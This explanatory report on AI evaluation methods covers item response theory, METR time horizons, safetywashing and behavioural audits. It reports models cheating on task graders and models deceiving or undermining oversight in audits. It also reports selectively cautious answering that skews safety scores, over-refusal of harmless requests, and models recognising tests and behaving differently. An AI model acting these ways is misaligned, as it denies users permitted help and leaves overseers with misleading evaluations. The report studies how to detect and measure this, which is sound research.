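The paper's advertised 99.9% reduction in questions compares 50 questions from one benchmark with the total for all ten. Using 50 from each benchmark takes 500 questions, which is still a reduction of about 98.7%. However, somebody must first run the full set on enough models to calibrate the method. It therefore suits a developer that tests hundreds of checkpoints on established benchmarks better than one with a new test.

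Abilities that Truong and colleagues estimated on the easier science questions also predicted how scores on the harder set would rise with compute. In a smaller experiment, they applied the method to repeated attempts, with 12 models, 120 questions and up to 2,500 answers per question. Its forecasts of pass@k were usually more accurate than the standard method's when both had 50 answers per question, but Truong and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

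### Safety benchmarks and short tests

A single scale works much worse for safety than for capability. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected 192 models' answers to 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability separately for each benchmark, then looked for common factors. One factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm".

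Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both had a strong negative correlation (−0.67 to −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. A model could therefore raise its average over the eight benchmarks by refusing more requests of every kind, since five of them reward refusing harmful requests and only one is dedicated to needless refusals. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to how strictly models refused. Publishing separate scores for refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones, and truthfulness would show these differences.

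The study also tested adaptive testing on models held out of the calibration. About ten adaptive items per benchmark produced rankings that correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, using 97% to 99% fewer items. The error in the estimated scores was 18% to 34% lower than with ten random items. If random error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, a random test would need only about 15 to 23 items to do as well. Random selection would therefore achieve most of the reduction in items, and adaptive selection adds a smaller one. At 50 items, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

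Adaptive testing is most useful when each item is expensive to run, as with long agent tasks. For a cheap multiple-choice test, a random sample of 100 questions is simpler and needs no calibration.

Item response theory can also flag suspicious results. A model that fails easy items but passes hard ones has an unlikely pattern of answers, even if its total score looks normal. To test this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either throughout the test or only on certain items. Their check for unlikely patterns, which wrongly flags about 10% of ordinary models, caught at least 80% of the runs with selective caution under every wording they tried. It caught only 35% of the runs with uniform caution, which look like those of a model that is simply more cautious. Comparing each model's score with its earlier score caught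 84% of the uniform cases. These models were following a simple instruction, and a model that deliberately varied its answers to avoid detection might be harder to catch.

### Too few models and changing items

Item response theory needs many test-takers to estimate the properties of each item, and there are far fewer AI models than exam candidates. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and fitted each half separately. On HarmBench, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 38% of that discrimination in the other, because chance had inflated many of the top estimates. Adding a prior, an assumption that pulls extreme estimates toward ordinary values, raised the share kept to 76%.

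Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that running the same model many times makes its answers more precise but adds no new test-takers, so the shortage remains. Variants of the same base model may not add much either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Takayama and Shimizu's method includes more models by combining those that provide probabilities with those that provide only answers. When they applied it to MMLU results from two leaderboards, estimated ability differed systematically between the two testing procedures, so a common scale doesn't remove the effect of the harness.

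Linking also assumes that an item keeps the same difficulty and discrimination for every group of test-takers. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, checked this with translated tests. They ran 102 models on 250 school maths problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on a version of MMLU in seven languages. They fitted each language separately and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every language ranks the items identically and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

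| Property of the items | Maths problems | MMLU, range across subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, one-parameter model | 0.54 | 0.51 to 0.66 |
| Discrimination, two-parameter model | 0.19 | 0.13 to 0.32 |

Difficulty carried over moderately well, but discrimination carried over poorly. The match was better between related languages. The correlation between item difficulties was 0.72 for German and Russian but 0.19 for French and Telugu.

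This matters for short tests because the information formula squares the discrimination. Dhar and colleagues kept the most informative half of the items and compared the resulting model rankings with those from the full test. For held-out models on MMLU, the correlation was 0.83 when they chose items with the two-parameter model and 0.69 with the three-parameter model. Choosing by difficulty alone gave a correlation of 1.00. That is surprisingly high for half a test and would be worth replicating. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger ones with better multilingual training might show more agreement.

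An item's difficulty can also change between generations of models. A question that required careful arithmetic in 2023 is trivial for a model that can run code, and a question becomes easy for any model trained on its leaked answer. Suppose an evaluator uses ten old items with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1.5 to place a new model whose true ability is also 1. The model should solve five on average, but if it has memorised the answers to three, it will average 6.5 and its estimated ability will be about 1.4. Every item calibrated on this model will then seem harder than it is, which will make ability estimates for the next generation too high.

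Evaluators can look for this drift the way Dhar and colleagues looked for translation problems. They can fit a scale separately for the old and new models, align the two scales using items that seem stable, and check which other items have moved. They can then drop the drifting items from the link or treat them as new ones. This requires running new models on some old items, even saturated ones, and some old models on new items.

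The ECI hasn't been fully tested against this problem, because it excludes models from before 2023. A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argued that adding older models and the benchmarks they saturated would show whether the method can still work when new benchmarks replace the current ones. This is a good suggestion, since the main purpose of a common scale is to remain useful after models saturate the benchmarks used to build it.

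### Rating what each item demands

Every method so far infers difficulty from which models fail, so the scale depends on the models in the sample. *General scales unlock AI evaluation* (2025) proposes rating the items directly. Its rubrics describe levels of demand on many separate scales, such as reasoning and specialist knowledge. A rater assigns each item a level on every scale, and a model's results then show what level of each demand it can usually handle.

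Suppose a medical question rates 4 for knowledge and 1 for reasoning, while a logic puzzle rates 1 for knowledge and 4 for reasoning. Model A solves only the medical questions and Model B solves only the logic puzzles. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 50% and get the same overall ability score. Separate scales for knowledge and reasoning would show which model to use in a hospital. They would also let an evaluator rate a new item before any model has tried it, which avoids the shortage of test-takers.

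But the ratings need their own validation. An item may demand less than it seems to, for example if a model can find the answer by eliminating absurd options. Raters, whether experts or model judges, also have the same weaknesses as graders. Wherever enough models have taken the test, evaluators can compare the ratings with fitted difficulties and inspect the items where the two disagree. For longer tasks, the time a skilled person takes to finish is a more concrete measure of difficulty.

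## Measuring ability by the human time a task takes

For someone deciding what work to give a model, it is more useful to know that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a programmer two hours than that its ability is 1.2 on an item-response scale. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has published such figures since March 2025. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. The hours measure the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works. When a model succeeds, it is usually several times faster than a person.

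Human time also allows very different tests to be placed on the same scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the original study combined three sets of tasks because no existing benchmark suited both GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs. The easiest set had 66 small steps that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds. The hardest set had research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

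### How METR calculates a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark as passed or failed.
2. It pays skilled people to do them as fast as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the model. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of two and eight hours give four hours. Where it has no reliable time, it usually relies on an expert's estimate.
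3. It chooses a harness for the model using a separate set of tasks, then runs the model about six times on each test task. People review any runs that look like cheating.
4. It fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of human time.
5. It reads off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes one of the longest tasks, which is to write code that matches payments arriving from different time zones and in different currencies. The specification is 3,000 words long, and the recorded human time is 23 hours and 37 minutes.

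The curve is the same S-shape as in item response theory, but the difficulty comes from people's times instead of from the models' failures. For a task that takes people time t,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where h is the model's 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and β separately for each model. It also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that 16 variants of one task count as much as four unrelated tasks.

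Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours, and each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6. Then β is about 0.87, because the formula uses natural logarithms.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 99% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 5 hours | 65% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the log-odds are ln 4, or 1.39. Because the log-odds fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles, the task has to be 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, or about a fifth as long. With a 50% horizon of ten hours, a company that needs four successes out of five should therefore plan around two-hour tasks.

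The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon varies between models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The ratio is about 11, which implies a slope of roughly 0.4 per doubling of task length. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

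A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length can also succeed every time on some tasks of that length and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### The series from 2025 to November 2026

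The 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take people at least eight hours, up from 14. The first five rows below are rounded values that Lee gave in April 2026. The last row comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

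| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (added May 2026) | At least 16 hours |

The measured growth rate depends on where the trend line starts. With the January suite, METR put the doubling time at 196 days over the whole series and 89 days since 2024. The horizon would grow about 4-fold a year at the first rate and about 17-fold at the second.

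By May, the suite could no longer measure the best models, and METR warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. On 20 November 2026 it released an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The reported doubling time is now about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The longer tasks help METR measure strong models, but their human times are estimates and therefore less certain.

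### Tasks that need judgment

The update also tested work that a program can't easily mark. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and maths, where software can check an answer immediately. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined and may take months to confirm. The tasks used to measure the main time horizon are therefore similar to the work that developers can most easily train models to do. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the same report, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

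The models' failure to design a useful evaluation is striking, but good ideas for evaluations are rare among people too. How much we can infer about the models from the failure depends on how often the same staff would find a human colleague's proposal useful.

Earlier work by METR found that horizons grew exponentially in other fields too, but from different starting points. METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Agents also did much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program checked it. A forecast that a model will soon do "month-long tasks" should therefore specify the kind of task.

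### Where the measure strains

The most serious problem before the November update was a shortage of long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, so the 95% interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview and from 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Lee points out that such wide intervals make it hard to tell whether progress sped up in early 2026 or the new models were measured less precisely.

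The human times are also rough. In a March 2026 analysis of its own assumptions, METR found that 80% of individual timed attempts fell within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of estimated times fell within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are probably too long, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually an overestimate. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the people METR timed are a very small and biased sample.

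A less obvious problem is that the curve's shape implies almost certain success on very easy tasks, which models occasionally fail. Those failures flatten the fitted curve, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR showed this by altering the data for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve the model's results. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

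A mistake found that month had a similar effect. METR's software subtracted a penalty proportional to β² when it fitted the curve, which made all the curves slightly too flat. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with smaller changes for earlier language models. Because the error inflated the newest models' horizons most, it also exaggerated recent growth.

The same analysis tried several other reasonable choices:

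| Change | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Use a different curve (recent models) | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Correct for noise in human times (best models) | About 30% lower, possibly 0% to 60% | About 20% higher, possibly 0% to 50% |
| Cap all human times at 8 hours (recent models) | 10% to 15% lower | Little change |
| Use only private tasks (Opus 4.6) | 40% lower | Lower for most recent models |

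Most of these changes lower the 50% figure, so METR's headline numbers for the best models of early 2026 were probably somewhat high, though most of the alternative estimates still fall within the published intervals. The private-task result came almost entirely from a few public tasks about optimising code, a kind of work at which Opus 4.6 seems especially good, so it may not be a sign of contamination. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.

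Cheating can affect the estimate more than any of this. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon came out at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. The estimate is lower if those runs count as failures than if they count as successes. Neither choice is clearly right, because a model that exploits a flaw in the marking program might or might not have been able to do the task without cheating. METR said in June 2026 that it couldn't give a robust value for the model.

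The growth rate of time horizons is more dependable than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to include the uncertainty in human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. For example, if every human time is twice as long as it should be, all the horizons double but the doubling time stays the same. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas most of METR's own corrections lower them.

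An error that grows with task length would change the trend. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the recorded times would understate the tasks' difficulty, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the method to another benchmark and finds a similar doubling time of 4.8 months. But it puts GPT-4 at 24 minutes and Opus 4.6 at about 38 hours, roughly six and three times METR's values. A figure such as "a 12-hour horizon" is therefore incomplete without the name of the task suite, just as a score is incomplete without its harness.

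### Benchmark hours and hours at work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on the company's researchers, shows how often coding agents complete real assignments. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Success varied widely with the kind of work. The figures below come from OpenAI's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

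| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. The figures would understate the real improvement if staff started delegating harder work, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

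These success rates are much lower than METR's horizons would suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares workplace and benchmark horizons at 80% success. He puts the workplace horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He extrapolates the benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, counting every five points as one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The benchmark horizon is 33 times the workplace horizon for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

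Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure in the agents' favour to account for failures caused by broken tools or by researchers assigning ambiguous or impossible tasks. He says the uncertainty in these adjustments doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

His benchmark figure is less well supported. A factor of 33 implies an 80% horizon of nearly nine hours, which METR hadn't measured for any model in the series he used. Mythos Preview had the longest horizon in that series, at about four hours, or 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Extrapolating to the newer models that researchers were using by October is reasonable, but about half of the factor depends on it.

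The main reply is that the two kinds of hours measure different things. METR's times are for people who have never seen the project, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who knows the code may need far less time. Naam himself reports estimates that the difference could be as much as tenfold, which would reduce his gap from 33 to about 3. The standard of success also differs, since a benchmark task ends when the tests pass, but a colleague may reject working code because it is hard to maintain.

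Errors in estimating the length of workplace tasks probably widen the gap further. If a researcher labels a two-hour job as ten minutes and the agent fails, the agent appears to have failed a ten-minute task. METR found that this kind of noise lowers 80% horizons in particular, and Naam's comparison uses the 80% level.

Naam also argues that OpenAI's workplace horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. The success rate matters here as well. A curve through OpenAI's two published groups of tasks, placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives these rough values:

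| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon at work | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon at work | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on the benchmark, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% values are far outside the two-to-eight-hour range of the data, so they are weak evidence on their own. Still, they suggest how agents could get much better at long jobs while remaining unreliable at short ones, roughly as Naam describes.

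Time horizons can also underestimate what agents can do. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR researcher, describes agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or moved a huge game to a new platform. Such jobs would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. All of these jobs had very clear specifications, which most work at OpenAI presumably lacks.

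A company could settle much of the dispute by timing both outside contractors and its own experts on a random sample of the tasks its researchers give to agents. It would also run one model on every task and score the results in two ways, with automatic tests and by asking the researchers whether they could use the work without repairing it. If the contractors take ten times as long as the experts, most of the gap comes from familiarity with the project. If agents pass the tests but researchers reject the work, the gap comes from the standard of success. If a large gap remains after correcting for both, Naam is right that benchmark tasks are easier for models than real work of the same length. Repeating the experiment with the same mix of tasks would show whether the gap is growing.

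Until someone does this, a manager should use the workplace figures to decide what to delegate. METR's series is better for comparing models over several years, because OpenAI's covers only part of one year and its tasks change from month to month.

### Predicting human time and comparing costs

Timing people is expensive, especially when tasks take weeks. BRIDGE avoids some of this work by predicting human time from model results. It estimates each task's difficulty with item response theory, then relates difficulty to the logarithm of human time on tasks that people have already done. For example, if tasks with a difficulty of 0 take people 15 minutes and tasks with a difficulty of 2 take four hours, human time quadruples with each unit of difficulty. A new task with a difficulty of 1 should then take about an hour, and one with a difficulty of 3 about 16 hours.

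The prediction is accurate only to the extent that tasks that are harder for models also take people longer. A model might port a large program easily because the original code specifies exactly what to write. BRIDGE would then estimate a low difficulty and a short human time, even if the job would take a programmer a month. BRIDGE also can't estimate the difficulty of a task that every model fails, so researchers still need to time people on the hardest new tasks.

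METR's expenditure horizon uses money instead of time, comparing what agents and people would have to spend to achieve the same improvement. This suits open-ended work with no natural end point, such as making a program faster. In another invented example, an agent cuts a program's running time from 100 seconds to 80 for $300, and engineers would charge $2,000 for the same result. Getting to 60 seconds might cost $20,000 with the agent and $6,000 with the engineers. A single pass mark at 80 seconds would not show that the agent is much more expensive than the engineers for the larger improvement.

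Cost is now a practical concern, since OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October at list prices, and the heaviest users about ten times as much. But a comparison in money changes whenever a developer cuts its prices, even if the model stays the same, so evaluators should also publish the tokens and hours behind each figure. They also need a reliable way to judge when two improvements are equal, which is easy for a program's speed and much harder for the quality of a research plan.

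## Measuring how a model tends to behave

An evaluator can show that a model is capable of a task with a few successes. A tendency takes more work to measure, because it is a rate. A coding agent that once deleted a file without permission might do it every day or never again, depending partly on what its users ask for. Its overall rate of overstepping is

rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_k r_k

where each r is how often the agent oversteps in one kind of situation, and each w is that situation's share of all use. Running the model gives the evaluator the r's. The w's come from the choice of test situations, often without anyone deciding on them. In this invented example, the test gives equal weight to three situations:

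| Situation | Share of test | Share of real use | Model A oversteps | Model B oversteps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work | 33.3% | 97% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| A missing permission | 33.3% | 2.9% | 5% | 3% |
| A missing permission and a deadline | 33.3% | 0.1% | 20% | 10% |
| Overall, on the test | | | 8.4% | 4.4% |
| Overall, in real use | | | 0.26% | 0.39% |

Model A looks about twice as bad as B on the test, but B oversteps about one and a half times as often in real use. The test is still useful because it shows that A handles pressure badly. A customer whose agents often work under pressure should prefer B. Evaluators should publish the rate for each situation so readers can apply their own weights. They should also use the prompts and harness that customers use. Tuning the prompt for a model's best performance makes sense when measuring a capability, but it changes the tendency.

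### Separating safety from capability

Some safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. To check for this, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, ran 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis to reduce each model's results to one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with every safety benchmark scored so that higher meant safer.

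| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising strong models) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Calibration error on MMLU | Stating a confidence that matches accuracy | 20% |
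| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around refusals | −31% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing from stereotypes | −37% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −88% |

If scores on a safety benchmark correlate strongly with general capability, a developer can expect to raise the score just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues found this in about half of the benchmarks they tested. They call it safetywashing when someone presents such a gain as progress on safety. A strongly negative correlation means the problem being measured gets worse as models grow, as it did for sycophancy and dangerous knowledge.

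The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of subject. Calibration error passed the check, but the Brier score, which researchers also use to measure calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. Suppose Model A is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, while Model B is right 95% of the time and always states 100%. A is perfectly calibrated and B is overconfident. If the Brier score covers only the chosen answer, A gets 0.24 and B gets 0.05. Lower is better, so B gets a much better score despite its overconfidence because it makes fewer mistakes.

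One objection is that capability can make a model safer. A model that gives fewer false answers about medicines will harm fewer patients, whether the improvement came from safety research or a larger training run. Ren and colleagues reply that the same growth also increases dangerous knowledge, so overall risk may not fall. They also argue that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that growth won't solve. Both points are reasonable, but they concern who deserves credit and where to direct research. TruthfulQA may still be useful to a hospital choosing between two models, even if its scores correlate highly with capability. A developer who claims credit for a safety method should show that the model scores higher than others of similar capability.

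The correlations are also imprecise. Chatbot Arena's was 62%, but with only 26 models, the 95% interval runs from roughly 30% to 81%. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low, so Arena's true correlation could be above or below that threshold.

Later work suggests that checking whether a benchmark is unrelated to capability isn't enough. A benchmark that rewards strict refusals, like several that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues examined, could pass that check and still favour a model that refuses harmless requests. Evaluators therefore also need to check convergent validity, which is whether the benchmark agrees with other measures of the same tendency.

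### Automated behavioural audits

Writing enough realistic situations by hand is slow, so developers increasingly have models do it. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool for this. An audit has four steps:

1. A researcher describes what to investigate in a short seed instruction, such as finding out whether the model will hide a mistake from its employer.
2. An auditor model turns this into a scenario and talks to the target model over many turns, playing the user and simulating the surroundings.
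3. A judge model scores the transcript on several kinds of behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy.
4. People review the transcripts that the judge found most worrying.

Petri's first demonstration covered 14 models and 111 seed instructions, and brought out behaviour such as deception and attempts to undermine oversight. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic later gave the project to a non-profit, Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). This makes the tool more independent of the company, whose models it tests.

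Petri explores many behaviours at once. Bloom, another Anthropic tool, starts from one behaviour and generates many situations that might bring it out, to measure how often it occurs. A team could use Petri to find a problem and Bloom to track it from one model to the next.

Neither kind of audit directly measures how often a model misbehaves in real use, because the auditor is looking for misbehavior. The auditor also reacts to what the target does, so two models given the same seed can end up in different conversations. If one model misbehaves more, it may be more prone to misbehavior, or the auditor may have pushed it harder. To separate these explanations, an evaluator can save the conversations up to the critical moment and have both models continue each one from there.

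An audit also needs a check against human labels, and simple agreement is misleading for uncommon behaviour. If people find deception in 10 of 200 transcripts, a judge that never flags anything agrees with them 95% of the time. A judge that flags 12 transcripts, including 8 of the 10, agrees 97% of the time. Cohen's kappa shows the difference much better, at 0 for the first judge and 0.71 for the second. People also need to label a random sample of the transcripts that the judge did not flag, because reviewing only those it rated most worrying reveals false alarms but not the cases it missed.

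Results also vary between runs. Suppose an evaluator runs the same 100 scenarios three times on one model and finds 14, 9 and 16 cases of deception. The average is 13, and chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 3.4, so the runs vary about as much as chance predicts. An evaluator who ran the audit only once on each of two models could easily mistake a chance difference of 5 cases for a real one. Rerunning the judge on the same transcripts shows how much of the variation comes from grading. When a stronger auditor model comes out, the evaluator should use it to re-audit some old target models, because it may find more problems in a model that hasn't changed.

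### Behaviours too rare to appear in a test

Some behaviours matter even if they happen once in a million conversations, and a test may never show them. If a behaviour has probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3 / n

If a behavior never occurs in 3,000 trials, its rate is probably below 0.1%. Within that limit, a service with a million conversations a day could still have up to 1,000 cases daily. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million trials in which the behavior never occurs.

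The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the 3,000 trials consist of 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and each scenario either always causes the behaviour or never does, the evaluator effectively has 30 trials and the upper limit is about 10%. Missed cases also raise the limit. If the judge detects only two-thirds of cases, the limit from 3,000 independent trials is 0.15%.

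*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from the same number of queries by estimating the probability that each one will produce the behaviour, even if it hasn't yet. This can be done by sampling many answers to the query or, with less computation, by calculating the probability the model assigns to one particular harmful answer. Most of the risk usually comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, so the researchers study how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases.

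They convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are. In practice, this means that −ln p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Here is an invented example in which the factor is 0.75:

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Chance that it produces the behaviour | Source |
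|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 2% | Forecast |

Evaluators can use the same curve to forecast how many queries will exceed a chosen probability, or the chance that at least one answer will be harmful. That chance can be high even if every query looks safe. If each of 100,000 queries has a 0.003% chance of producing a harmful answer, the probability of at least one harmful answer is about 95%.

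Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Over all their settings, including those with as few as 100 queries, the share was 72%. The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimating the risk could lead a developer to release an unsafe model, and the simpler method did so 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

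Most of these results concern the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a revealing keyword. The method's average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, and in 75% of cases it correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

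The method is promising for estimating the risk from more queries of the same kind, but it can't forecast the effect of new kinds. Real attackers change their approach after a refusal, and ordinary users find uses that nobody tested. The experiments also stopped at 500,000 queries, far below the volume of a popular chatbot. A developer should treat a low forecast as a reason to continue to a limited, monitored release, then refit the curve using queries from it.

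### When a model recognises the test

All of these measurements assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. A model that recognises a test may behave better, or it may behave worse because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences. If a is the share of test scenarios the model recognises, then

measured rate = (1 − a) × rate when unaware + a × rate when aware

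Suppose a model deceives users 10% of the time when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested and 2% when it does. If it recognises 10% of the test scenarios, the measured rate is 9.2%. If its successor behaves identically but recognises 60%, the measured rate falls to 5.2%. Deception seems to have nearly halved, although users would see no change. Adding scenarios wouldn't remove this bias, and it grows with every generation that gets better at spotting tests.

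The most direct way to measure whether a model recognizes a test is to ask it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked them questions such as whether the conversation was part of a test. Each model's score is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families. However, the Anthropic comparison runs from a small Haiku model to a large Opus one, so it doesn't separate the effect of size from that of newer training.

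The results depend on which questions and transcripts the evaluator uses. A fixed set of questions underestimated some models' AUROC by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues chose up to five questions for each model. Which model wrote the real-use transcripts also explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like they seemed, and Claude's conversations looked more like real use to every judge. A poor mix of transcripts can therefore change which model appears most aware.

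The ability to recognise a test when asked is different from the tendency to think about it unprompted. To measure this tendency, evaluators usually search a model's written reasoning for remarks that it is being tested. These remarks can become much more common during training. According to Li and colleagues, the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported a rise from 20% to 80%. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported a rise from 2% to 20.6% during an OpenAI training run.

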